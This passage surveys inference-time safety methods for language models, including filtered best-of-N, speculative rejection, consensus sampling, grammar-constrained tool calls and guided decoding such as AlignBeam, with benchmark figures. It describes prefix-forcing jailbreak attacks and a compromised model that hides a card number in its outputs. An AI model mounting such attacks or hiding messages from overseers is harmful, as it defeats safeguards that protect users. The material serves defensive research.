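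To see how often this happens in practice, the team drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, for each of 714 harmful prompts. They filtered the answers with Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B and had a separate classifier judge the results. With the reward model Beaver, the share of returned answers that were harmful rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With the reward model Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The answers and the filter's decisions were identical, so the difference came only from how the reward models ranked the answers. An operator therefore can't judge such a system by the filter's error rate.

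A plain rejection loop avoids this problem because it doesn't rank answers. The first answer to pass is a random draw from all answers that would pass, so harmful answers are no more common among the loop's results than among passing answers in general. As a control, Wachi and colleagues chose at random among the passing answers and saw no comparable rise.

Another remedy is to stop drawing samples before wrong answers rank highest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies this for problems with checkable answers. Correct answers may score higher on average, but if the scores of wrong answers vary more, wrong answers eventually get the highest scores as more samples are drawn. A rule that stops early only when the average scores of correct and wrong answers differ by at least 1.0 kept 57% of the opportunities to prevent this, and stopping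 could do harm on only 0.4% of problems.

### Stopping weak answers before they are finished

A rejected answer wastes less compute if the service abandons it early. In a rejection loop, the mean number of rejected attempts before a success is *q* ÷ (1 − *q*). If the filter stops each of them after a share *s* of a full answer's length, the total amount written, in full answers, is

1 + *s* × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*).

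If the filter rejects 90% of answers to a prompt, getting one that passes takes ten full answers on average. If the filter can spot a bad answer after a fifth of its length, the nine rejected answers and the accepted one together take only as much generation as 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 full answers. Acceptable answers keep their exact relative frequencies only if the filter never stops one that would have passed.

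*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version of this idea for best-of-N. Each answer's key-value cache grows as the model writes, so a GPU's memory is mostly empty at the start. Speculative Rejection fills it by starting far more answers than the GPU has memory to finish, up to several thousand. Whenever memory is about to run out, a reward model scores the partial answers, and the system drops the lowest-scoring share and continues with the rest.

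Dropping low-scoring answers early works because early scores help predict final ones. Sun and colleagues give the example of a request for help with robbing a bank account. An answer that began by warning the user never to do this scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end, while one that began to describe hackers' methods scored −1.88 partway through and −0.50 at the end. In another example with 1,000 answers, dropping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at the 256-token mark would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens. This is an ideal case, since the winner can't be identified in advance.

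Speculative Rejection, run with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU, reached reward scores that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 of these GPUs to match. The comparison measured general answer quality, not safety, and the best-of-N baseline ran on a standard software library, which may account for part of the gap. The gain was smaller with the instruction-tuned version of the model because its answers were shorter, which left fewer chances to drop any of them.

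Later work has looked for ways around two weaknesses. A dropped answer is lost even if it would have ended well, as *Selective Regenerative Decoding* (2026) points out, and scoring adds to the compute required. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 8B by forcing its answers to begin with a few harmful words, and used the much smaller Llama Guard 3 1B to score what followed. They compared best-of-N with beam search and tree search, two methods that repeatedly score partial answers and extend the promising ones. When each method used about 90 trillion operations, attacks succeeded roughly 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against tree search.

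The searches did worse because they used so much compute on scoring. Doubling the number of continuations that beam search tried at each step lowered the attack success rate from 78% to 56% but raised the compute from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Qiu and colleagues addressed this with a scoring model that rates every possible next token in one call, and with it their search outperformed best-of-N. However, the tests of beam search and tree search appear to have used only about 32 prompts, because their success rates are all multiples of 1/32.

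### Giving up when several models disagree

Every method so far needs a filter or scoring model that can recognize harm. Some harm is undetectable by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image, or a carefully planted security hole in a long program. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the filter with a comparison between several models. They assume that at least *s* of *k* models are safe, without knowing which. Each round of consensus sampling has three steps:

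1. The system picks one of the *k* models at random and has it write an answer.
2. It calculates how likely each of the *k* models was to write that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all *k*.

If no round accepts an answer, the system abstains after *R* rounds.

Suppose there are three models, two of them safe, and an ordinary answer has likelihoods of 0.008, 0.009 and 0.010 under them. The two lowest average 0.0085 and all three average 0.009, so the system accepts the answer with probability 0.0085 ÷ 0.009, or about 94%. If a compromised model writes an answer with a hidden message, the likelihoods might be 0.9, 0.0002 and 0.0001. The two lowest then average 0.00015 and all three average 0.3001, so the acceptance probability is about 0.05%.

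Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of releasing an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. In any one round, the chance of releasing a particular answer is the average of its *s* lowest likelihoods across the models. That is at most its average likelihood under the *s* safest models, so the risk in one round is at most those models' average risk, and the risk over *R* rounds is at most *R* times that. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", including one that nobody has written down.

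The guarantee doesn't cover how often the system answers. If *Z* is the chance that one round accepts something, the system abstains with probability (1 − *Z*)^*R*, as in a rejection loop with *q* = 1 − *Z*. For *Z* to be large, the safe models must be in the majority and must often give the same answers similar probabilities. Kalai and colleagues measure this overlap by taking the lowest probability that any safe model gives each answer and adding these up. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the system abstains at most 0.9^*R* of the time. Getting that below 1% takes 44 rounds, so the risk could be up to 44 times that of the safe models. That may be acceptable if their risk is one in a billion, but not if it is one in a hundred.

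The team tested the method on 30 image prompts with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as tokens. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each of its images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to 23% with two, 10% with three and zero with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third stood out by giving its own image a probability of 100%.

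The main obstacle for text is that two good language models may word the same long answer differently. Their overlap can shrink exponentially with length, so the system would almost always abstain. The method is more promising for short or tightly constrained answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. It does little against jailbreaks that work on many models at once, because there is then no safe majority to rely on.

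*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes storing rejected answers to reduce abstention. In one version, if all *R* rounds fail, the system flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the stored answers that came closest to acceptance. This halves the abstention rate, but the user sometimes gets an answer the system had already rejected.

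## The case for hard limits on each token: constrained decoding

A rejection loop throws away text that the model has already written. Constrained decoding avoids this by applying the rule before each token is chosen instead of after the answer is complete. If a token would break the rule, software sets its probability to zero, so the model can't pick it. This works only for rules that a program can check exactly, such as a data format or a list of approved tools. For those rules, advocates say constrained decoding offers a guarantee that no classifier can give and adds almost no waiting time.

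### How a rule becomes a token mask

The operator writes the rule as a grammar, a formal description of every permitted output. At each step, an engine computes a token mask, which marks the tokens that may come next. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines an ordinary token as allowed if some continuation after it leads to a complete permitted output, and the token that ends the answer as allowed only if the text is already complete.

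Suppose an AI agent may call only three tools, read_file, read_log and send_note, each with a whole number as its argument. A permitted call looks like this:

`{"tool": "read_file", "id": 42}`

The engine tracks the text with an automaton, a simple machine that moves from state to state as characters arrive. With simplified tokens and invented probabilities, the steps are:

1. Every call has to begin with `{"tool": "`.
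2. The next token can be `read_` or `send_`. The model gives each 50%, and the mask changes nothing.
3. After `read_`, the model gives `file` 60%, `log` 30% and `mail` 10%. No approved tool has the name read_mail, so the engine sets `mail` to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.9. They become 66.7% and 33.3%.
4. The text `", "id": ` has to follow.
5. The argument starts with a digit. After that, the model can add more digits or close the bracket, and then it has to stop.

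Steps 1 and 4 allow only one option, so the server can insert the text and process all its tokens in one pass, as in prefill. This shortcut, called fast-forwarding, saves decoding steps.

A fixed number of states is enough for this rule. Formats that allow brackets to be nested to any depth need a context-free grammar and a parser that tracks which brackets are still open. Agents also write ordinary text between tool calls. The engine described in *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves that text unconstrained until the model writes the marker for a tool, then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments.

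### A guarantee without retries

If the engine enforces the grammar exactly, every finished output obeys it. An agent that can act only through the three tools above can't delete a file, however an attacker words the prompt, whereas a classifier could only make the deletion unlikely.

Retrying can also be impractical when the format is strict. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test files in a strict layout for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 answers met the layout requirements. At that rate, a rejection loop would need 250 attempts on average to produce a valid file, while constrained decoding needs one.

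### What the masks cost

A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, and checking each one at every step would be slow. *XGrammar* (2024) describes an engine that does most of this checking in advance, because the validity of most tokens depends only on the current position in the grammar. The engine checks the remaining tokens while the model writes, and it overlaps its work with the GPU's. It ran up to 100 times faster than earlier engines.

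Another engine, llguidance, takes about 50 microseconds of processor time per token, according to the notes to *llguidance 1.7.0* (Moskal, 2026). That is 0.25% of the 20 milliseconds per token in the earlier invented example. Li and colleagues measured about 250 microseconds for llguidance with one tool-calling format and more than 1,000 with another, or 1.25% and more than 5% of the same 20 milliseconds.

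The engine also has to compile the grammar before it can make masks, which can delay the first token. Compiling in advance doesn't help much when each request comes with different tools. Li and colleagues gave each of 100 requests 100 tools chosen at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar recurred, but about 80% of the smaller structures inside them did. XGrammar-2 reuses those structures and puts off some of the remaining work until it is needed. It compiled tool-calling grammars in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar. In tests on an Nvidia RTX 5090 with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, XGrammar-2 came within 6% of the speed without constraints.

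A slow engine reduces throughput more on a busy server. With Llama-3.1-8B and one request at a time, the original XGrammar produced 83 tokens per second, 14% fewer than XGrammar-2's 96. With 128 requests at once, it produced 738, 62% fewer than XGrammar-2's 1,938. Batching lowers the GPU time per token, but every request still needs its own mask. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports the same effect of batch size. It also reports smaller differences between engines with larger models, because the models' own computation takes up more of the time.

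Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, call the overhead of existing engines on complex grammars intractable. Their method, which shrinks the set of tokens to check, cut latency by up to 75 times, but on the hardest grammars generation still took about 1.2 to 2 times as long as without constraints.

Fast-forwarding can save more time than the masks add. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports a test with six JSON formats and one request at a time. Unconstrained generation ran at 137 tokens per second, while llguidance ran at 103 with masks alone and 143 with fast-forwarding, which supplied 28% of the tokens. The constrained outputs were also shorter, at 343 tokens instead of 570, so the total time fell from 4.15 seconds to 3.34 with masks alone and to 2.41 with fast-forwarding.

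### How well engines handle real formats

JSON is a common text format for exchanging data between programs, and a JSON schema specifies which fields a JSON document must have and what each can contain. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six constrained decoding systems on them. The table shows results for medium-sized schemas from GitHub, with 30 to 100 fields each.

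| System | Compile time | Time to first token | Time per output token | Schemas accepted | Schemas with valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | none | 0.20 s | 16.7 ms | 100% | 38% |
| Guidance | 0.01 s | 0.54 s | 7.6 ms | 79% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 0.06 s | 0.30 s | 29.1 ms | 77% | 57% |
| Outlines | 8.05 s | 8.38 s | 46.6 ms | 72% | 29% |
| XGrammar | tested separately | tested separately | tested separately | 79% | 52% |
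| OpenAI | not tested | not tested | not tested | 13% | 12% |

The times are medians for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one Nvidia A100 handling one request at a time. The last two columns come from the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, except for OpenAI's system, which used its own model. XGrammar couldn't run on the same serving software. On other software, it took 65.5 milliseconds per token, while Guidance took 44.2.

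Guidance started later than the unconstrained model but then generated tokens more than twice as fast, mainly through fast-forwarding. At these speeds, a 500-token output would take 4.3 seconds with Guidance, 8.5 seconds with no constraint, and about 32 seconds with Outlines. Outlines also produced valid output for fewer schemas than the unconstrained model, largely because it ran out of time. OpenAI's system accepted few schemas but nearly always produced valid output for those it accepted.

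These figures are for software from early 2025. The rankings warrant some caution because Moskal, who wrote llguidance, also co-wrote JSONSchemaBench, in which Guidance did best. Li and colleagues also found their own engine fastest.

The share of valid outputs is well below 100% even for the best engine, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the engine translates the rule. Geng and colleagues also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 feature groups. XGrammar let through some invalid output in 38 groups, and Guidance did so in only one. But Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 groups, against three for XGrammar. For a safety rule, failing to compile is better than letting invalid output through, because the operator notices it.

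Serving software can also ignore a constraint without warning, as it did for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b when *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tested eight models. In the same tests, constrained decoding with a small DeepSeek model wrongly rejected well-formed text on about one request in five. An operator who relies on a rule for safety should therefore also check the finished output, which takes very little computing when the rule is formal.

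Constraints did not reduce answer quality in Geng and colleagues' tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 80.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, without constraints and 81.6% to 83.8% with them. On two other reasoning tasks, the constrained scores were equal or up to 3.3 percentage points higher. The format let the model reason in one field before it filled in a short answer in another, so the mask rarely affected the reasoning.

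### Rules about form and rules about meaning

A grammar can list approved tools, require a number in a field, or ban a string. It can't express "gives no help with a weapon", because people can word the same instructions in too many ways to list. A ban on "cyanide" would block a detective story that mentions it, but not a recipe that used a misspelling or another language. Judging meaning takes a learned score, which guided generation uses.

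The same limit applies inside a tool call. The grammar in the example lets the agent read file 42 even if the user has no right to see it, and a free-text field can hold anything. Verma (2026) titles one chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models* "Valid JSON Is Not a Correct Tool Call". *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) likewise limits the guarantee to the output's form, which doesn't ensure that the output is correct or that the model ever finishes. Constrained decoding therefore protects best when the harm comes from the type of action, such as deleting a file, and worst when it comes from what the text says.

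A badly designed grammar can weaken other protections. If it permits only tool calls, a model trained to refuse harmful requests cannot refuse them. If the model puts 99% of its probability on a refusal, the mask removes that 99% and scales up the remaining 1%, so the agent makes a call that it would otherwise almost never make. The operator can avoid this by adding a refusal to the permitted outputs.

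### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masks can also distort choices among permitted outputs. In the earlier example, the model gives `read_` and `send_` 50% each. Suppose that after `send_`, it gives `email` 99% and `note` only 1%. `send_email` is not an approved tool, but the mask allows `send_` because `send_note` is. If the model writes `send_`, it then has to continue with `note`.

| Tool call | Model without constraint | Retrying until a call passes | Masking each token |
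|---|---|---|---|
| read_file | 30% | 65.9% | 33.3% |
| read_log | 15% | 33.0% | 16.7% |
| send_note | 0.5% | 1.1% | 50% |
| send_email or read_mail (not approved) | 54.5% | 0% | 0% |

Half of the masked agent's calls send a note, which the model would almost never do without the mask. A rejection loop, which keeps the model's original proportions, sends a note 1.1% of the time and needs 2.2 attempts on average. The KL divergence from the model is 0.79 for the loop and 2.36 for masking.

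The distortion comes from the rescaling at each step. If permitted tokens hold a share α of the probability, masking multiplies each of their probabilities by 1/α. For a complete output, these factors multiply:

masked probability = model's probability ÷ (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ).

For send_note, the shares are 1 and 0.01, so its probability rises by a factor of 100. For read_file, the shares are 1 and 0.9, so the factor is only 1.11. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains that the effect can build up over a long output if permitted tokens have low probability at many steps.

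Masking can also lead the model into text that it can't finish sensibly. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it can't add the rest of "mortgage". With some grammars, the model may keep opening brackets and never close them all.

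*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on accuracy by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translate 1,034 questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. With masking, 52.5% of the queries returned the right result, compared with 57.6% with a rejection loop, which averaged 2.06 attempts per question. This is compatible with JSONSchemaBench's better results, because an SQL grammar restricts the whole answer, while the JSON format left most of the text free.

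### Looking ahead to how the output can end

The exact correction is to weigh each token by the chance that the output will end up valid. Park and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name grammar-aligned decoding, as Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues recount. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the formula as

corrected probability = model's probability × (chance of a valid ending after the token ÷ chance before it).

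Without a mask, the chance of a valid ending is 1% after `send_` and 90% after `read_`. The two are equally likely, so the chance before either is written is 45.5%. The corrected probability of `send_` is therefore 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 0.455, or 1.1%, the same as with the rejection loop.

For real text, nobody can calculate the chance of a valid ending, because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that every permitted start will lead to a valid ending. Whenever it finds a forbidden continuation, it subtracts that continuation's probability from the estimate. The estimates converge to the exact values, but this can take thousands of samples. On the SQLite test files, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the correct distribution than samples from plain masking.

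Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, replaced this search with a small model that they trained in advance. They let Mistral-7B write 1,000 outputs for each grammar without constraints, then trained a logistic regression to predict from the parser's current state and the next token whether the output would end up valid. Collecting the outputs costs 1,000 ordinary generations per grammar, and the training takes at most five minutes. Averaged over 14 grammars for short logical formulas, the results were:

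| Method | KL divergence from the correct distribution | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.35 | 16.62 |
| Trained correction | 0.04 | 2.52 |

The trained correction was slightly faster than masking, probably because it avoided openings that required long endings. It beat masking on three of the four SQL queries tested. ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output with a full SQL grammar.

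Another repair, from Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, starts with a masked output and repeatedly proposes replacements. It accepts each one with a probability that depends on how much masking inflated the probabilities of the current output and the replacement. In the simplest version, applied to the tool example, a switch from send_note to read_file is always accepted, while a switch back is accepted only 1.1% of the time. On one set of benchmarks, ten rounds of this version reduced KL divergence to about a fifth of masking's, with roughly ten times as much generation.

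Parys and colleagues instead improved the rejection loop. After each attempt, their algorithm uses the grammar to find every forbidden branch along the path the model took, and removes those branches from later attempts. In the tool example, the first attempt passes 45.5% of the time. If it produces send_email, the loop removes that call's 49.5% share, and the next attempt passes with probability 0.455 ÷ 0.505, or 90%. Acceptable outputs keep their exact proportions. On the SQL questions, this loop reached 57.8% accuracy with only 1.11 attempts per question, so it avoided the loss from masking with about 11% more attempts. It did less well when forbidden outputs had little in common. On one task with SQLite test files, it couldn't get 100 valid files from the Qwen models in 2,000 attempts.

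### Rejecting one token at a time

Lipkin and colleagues applied rejection to single tokens. Their method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, draws a token from the model's probabilities and checks only that token against the rule. If the rule forbids it, the method removes it and draws again from the remaining tokens. The model has already calculated the probabilities for this step, so a rejection requires another rule check but no extra run of the model.

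After `send_`, ordinary rejection would need 100 draws on average to get `note`. The adaptive version needs at most two, because it never draws `email` twice. In one of Lipkin and colleagues' tests, it typically checked two or three tokens per step instead of the whole vocabulary. This makes it practical to enforce rules that no fast grammar engine supports, such as requiring that a plan work in a simulation.

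By itself, this gives the same distribution as masking, including the distortion. To correct it, the method estimates α, the share of probability on permitted tokens. It continues drawing until it finds a second permitted token, though it still uses the first, and calculates

estimate of α = (1 − probability of tokens rejected before the first success) ÷ (1 + total number of rejections).

After `send_`, the method usually draws `email` first and gets an estimate of (1 − 0.99) ÷ 2, or 0.5%. Occasionally it draws `note` first and gets 50% or 100%. The average over all cases is exactly the true value, 1%.

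The method writes several drafts in parallel and multiplies each draft's weight by these estimates. As it writes, it tends to drop drafts with low weights and copy those with high ones. If five of ten drafts begin with `send_` and five with `read_`, the two groups have total weights of about 0.05 and 4.5. Choosing a draft in proportion to its weight then gives `send_` about 1.1% of the time, which is the correct rate.

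The next table gives accuracy and average seconds per task for versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | No constraint | Single-token rejection, one draft | Ten whole answers, discarding invalid ones | Single-token rejection with weights, five drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions into SQL | 53.0% (0.79 s) | 56.9% (1.07 s) | 60.0% (2.76 s) | 60.8% (5.33 s) |
| JSON documents | 68.3% (2.37 s) | 78.1% (3.78 s) | 84.5% (6.24 s) | 90.3% (10.51 s) |
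| Goals for a planning program | 3.2% (1.07 s) | 18.0% (0.77 s) | 20.5% (4.55 s) | 52.8% (2.62 s) |
| Text matching a pattern | 57.0% (0.10 s) | 99.3% (0.13 s) | 78.1% (0.28 s) | 99.0% (0.36 s) |

The weights helped most on planning goals, where they nearly tripled accuracy. On SQL, five weighted drafts took almost twice as long as ten whole answers, and the difference in accuracy was within the margin of error. On pattern matching, a single draft was already nearly perfect. The JSON scores are below 100% because the checker could detect only some violations before the document was complete.

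Lipkin and colleagues report a speedup of about 50 times over masking, from 6.91 to 0.13 seconds on pattern matching. The masking program in that comparison checked every token in the vocabulary one by one, because the patterns were too complex for the shortcuts in engines such as XGrammar. The gain would be much smaller for an ordinary JSON format or tool list, where those engines are already fast.

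## The case for guided generation: changing token probabilities and internal activations

Guided generation applies a learned assessment of meaning at each decoding step. A grammar can't assess meaning, and a filter on answers can't assess anything until the model has written some text. Advocates of guided generation argue that a service should act before the model writes harmful text, by making the tokens that lead to it less likely.

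They also value that the model's weights stay frozen, so an operator can add a limit for one customer, adjust its strength or drop it without retraining. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make this case for specialist models, because fine-tuning on medical or financial text can erode a model's refusals. They cite earlier research in which as few as 100 harmless training examples did so. But guidance requires access to the model's token probabilities or activations, so it mainly suits companies that run the model themselves.

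### Weighting each token by the chance of a safe ending

The exact correction for grammars multiplies each token's probability by the chance of a valid ending. Guided generation uses the same formula with "safe" in place of "valid":

P(token | text so far, safe) = P(token | text so far) × P(safe | text so far, token) ÷ P(safe | text so far).

This is Bayes' rule. The left side is the token's probability among only the answers that end safely. The divisor is the same for every token, so software only has to multiply and then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

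Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked house, and the answer so far is "You could". The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Model's probability | Chance of a safe ending | Guided probability | With double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| call | 30% | 99% | 55% | 71% |
| pick | 50% | 20% | 19% | 5% |
| try | 20% | 70% | 26% | 24% |

The token "pick" becomes less likely because most continuations explain how to pick a lock, but it remains possible since some are harmless, such as "pick up the spare key from a neighbour".

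If guidance could estimate the chance of a safe ending exactly, it would produce the same distribution of answers as a rejection loop. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance of a safe ending after that token, divided by the chance before it. Over a complete answer, the product of these ratios is the final chance divided by the initial one. For a safe answer, the final chance is 1 and the initial one is 1 − *q*, where *q* is the rejection rate. The answer's probability is therefore multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *q*), as in the loop, but the model writes only one answer.

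Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give a more general form:

new score = log(token's probability) + *w* × *r*(text so far, token).

Here *r* is any measure of quality or safety, and *w* sets the strength of the guidance. If *r* is the logarithm of the chance of a safe ending and *w* is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule again. The last column of the table uses *w* = 2, which squares the chance of a safe ending.

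As with grammars, nobody can calculate the true chance for real text. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### Four estimators and their cost

FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier on partial texts, labeling each one according to the complete text. This labeling caused problems for Anthropic's probe, which has to flag harm clearly, but it suits guidance. If half the texts that share an opening turn out to be harmful, the correct score for that opening is 50%.

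GeDi (Krause and colleagues, 2020) uses a small language model with a "safe" and an "unsafe" mode. It compares the probabilities the two modes give a token and converts their ratio into a probability of safety. Running the small model twice, once in each mode, is enough to score every token in the vocabulary.

ARGS (Khanov and colleagues, 2024) adds each candidate token to the text and scores the result with an ordinary reward model. This needs no new training, but the reward model was trained on complete answers, so its scores for fragments are unreliable. Its successor, PARGS, trains the reward model on fragments, but this relies on the assumption that every fragment of a better answer is also better.

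Controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to predict a finished answer's reward from a partial answer. Chittepu and colleagues consider it the most principled of the three reward-based methods.

The amount of compute depends on how many times the scorer runs. Suppose the main model has 8 billion parameters and the scorer has 3 billion. The main model then needs about 16 billion operations per token, and the scorer needs about 6 billion. The figures in the table are for a scorer that keeps its own key-value cache.

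| Method | Scorer runs per token written | Extra arithmetic, relative to the main model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring 50 candidate tokens separately (FUDGE, ARGS) | 50 | 1,875% |
| Two modes that cover the whole vocabulary (GeDi) | 2 | 75% |
| One run that rates every next token | 1 | 38% |
| Filter that reads the answer once | 1 | 38% |

Chittepu and colleagues built their version of controlled decoding to rate every possible next token in one run, as Qiu and colleagues did with their search method.

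The last two rows use the same amount of arithmetic but can cause very different delays. A filter can process a finished answer in one pass, while guidance has to run the scorer at every step. If both networks share a chip that serves one user, reading the scorer's weights makes each step about 38% longer. At 20 milliseconds per token, that adds 3.7 seconds to a 500-token answer. A scorer that rates all tokens at once needs only the text so far, so it can run on a second chip at the same time as the main model. A scorer that rates candidates separately can't, because the main model has to generate them first.

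### Choosing how strongly to steer

Stronger guidance makes answers safer but usually less helpful, and developers have often set the balance by trial and error. The Lagrangian method of Chittepu and colleagues sets it from data. Like Pandit and colleagues' best-of-N score, it subtracts a penalty for harm:

score = reward − λ × cost.

The developer sets a limit on the average cost. The method then draws 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and calculates how the average cost would change if answers with higher scores became more likely. Because the average cost never rises as λ grows, a binary search can find the λ that meets the limit.

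With Llama-3.2-3B and best-of-20, the average safety score without a penalty was −3.5, where lower is safer. Keeping the average at or below −4 required a penalty weight λ of 0.6. A limit of −4.25 required 1.7, and −4.5 required 17.4. No value of λ could reach −5, because reweighting a frozen model's answers can't make the average safer than the safest answers the model generates.

The theory covers choosing among complete answers, so λ is a reasonable setting for token-by-token guidance but comes with no guarantee there. The limit also applies to the average across answers, which can stay within the limit even if a few answers are very harmful.

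The team compared methods on 1,024 test prompts. According to separate reward and cost models, best-of-N with the calibrated λ had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that left the weights frozen. ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding made answers less harmful but also less helpful than the unguided model's. This agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that best-of-N resisted attacks better than ordinary guided search at equal compute. Controlled decoding did much better when GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, but GPT-4o-mini tended to give helpfulness and harmlessness similar ratings. Safe-RLHF, which trains the model itself, had the best balance under both evaluations.

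### Mixing in a safer model

A second language model can replace the scorer. Proxy Tuning, for example, takes a token's probability under a small safety-trained model and divides it by the token's probability under the same small model before that training. It then multiplies the main model's probability for the token by this ratio instead of by an estimated chance of safety.

Such methods normally require both models to share a vocabulary, which rules out many pairs. Chawla and colleagues' AlignBeam removes that requirement. It combines a specialist model with an "anchor", the small safety-trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in five steps:

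1. Both models read the prompt and calculate probabilities for the next token.
2. Software converts the anchor's 50 most probable tokens to text and looks up the matching tokens in the specialist's vocabulary. It drops any without a single match, about 12% when the models come from different families.
3. For each remaining token, it averages the two models' probabilities and rescales the results. The three most probable tokens begin three separate answers.
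4. Each answer grows by five more tokens under the same mixing.
5. The specialist finishes all three answers alone. A small language model rates their harm from 1 to 5, and the user gets the safest.

Suppose the specialist would start its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 80% of the time and "I" 5% of the time, while the anchor would start with "Sure" 1% of the time and "I", as in "I cannot help", 90% of the time. Averaging gives "Sure" 40.5% and "I" 47.5%, so "I" is now the more likely first word. Averaging can therefore introduce a refusal that the specialist would rarely write, whereas multiplying by a chance of safety only rescales the probabilities the specialist already assigns.

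The team tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three specialized in medicine, finance and mathematics, and two were general models without chat training. One measure counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 22 phrases, such as "sorry" or "illegal". The other used each benchmark's own classifier. These are the averages over the five models.

| Harmful prompts from | Refusals before | Refusals with AlignBeam | Judged safe before | Judged safe with AlignBeam |
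|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 38.1% | 91.5% | 66.5% | 97.2% |
| HarmBench, standard | 25.9% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 89.2% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 19.0% | 72.3% | 55.1% | 85.5% |
| Sorry-Bench | 27.4% | 59.7% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 19.5% | 21.0% | 26.8% | 31.4% |

(For WildJailbreak, the paper's own average before AlignBeam is 28.7%, which leaves out the mathematics model.)

Most of the gain comes from the first few tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B and a stronger weight on the anchor, the refusal rate on AdvBench was 17.5% without AlignBeam, 92.7% with three mixed tokens and 97.3% with twenty. This also explains the poor result on WildJailbreak, whose longer prompts can lead to harm after the mixing has stopped. When mixing stopped after six tokens, the mathematics model would write a refusal and then answer anyway, so the team used twenty.

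AlignBeam helps most when the main model has little safety training. It lowered the share of WildJailbreak answers judged safe from 62.2% to 52.0% when applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already has such training. The AdvBench refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no safety training, fell from 94.4% to 69.4% when the anchor also lacked it.

On harmless tasks, accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, from 77.0% to 76.6% in mathematics and from 13.1% to 12.7% in medicine. But those tests used a setting that needed less compute, with one answer, no harm rating and a more permissive instruction to the anchor, so they don't show how much accuracy would be lost under the settings used for the safety results. The medical score also started so low that a loss would be hard to detect.

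### What AlignBeam's slowdowns measure

Chawla and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The "fixed opening" in the table starts every answer with a refusal phrase and lets the model continue. The team measured the slowdowns, shown as ranges, per harmful prompt on one Nvidia RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell GPU, relative to the unprotected model.

| Method | AdvBench refused | HarmBench refused | Harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench-Hard) | Slowdown |
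|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | none |
| Fixed opening | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% | 2.4–3.2× |
| Llama Guard filter on answers, three per prompt | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.6% | 3.9–5.5× |
| AlignBeam, default | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% | 4.6–6.6× |

AlignBeam's low-compute setting, which writes one answer and mixes three tokens, takes about twice as long as generation without protection and keeps roughly 80% of the safety gain. On Qwen3-8B-Base, top-k contrastive decoding, which also combines two models' probabilities, took 4.8 to 5.4 times as long, and Proxy Tuning took 4.9 to 5.4 times as long.

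AlignBeam refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama Guard but also let more harmful ones through. A fixed opening did about as well as AlignBeam with roughly half the slowdown.

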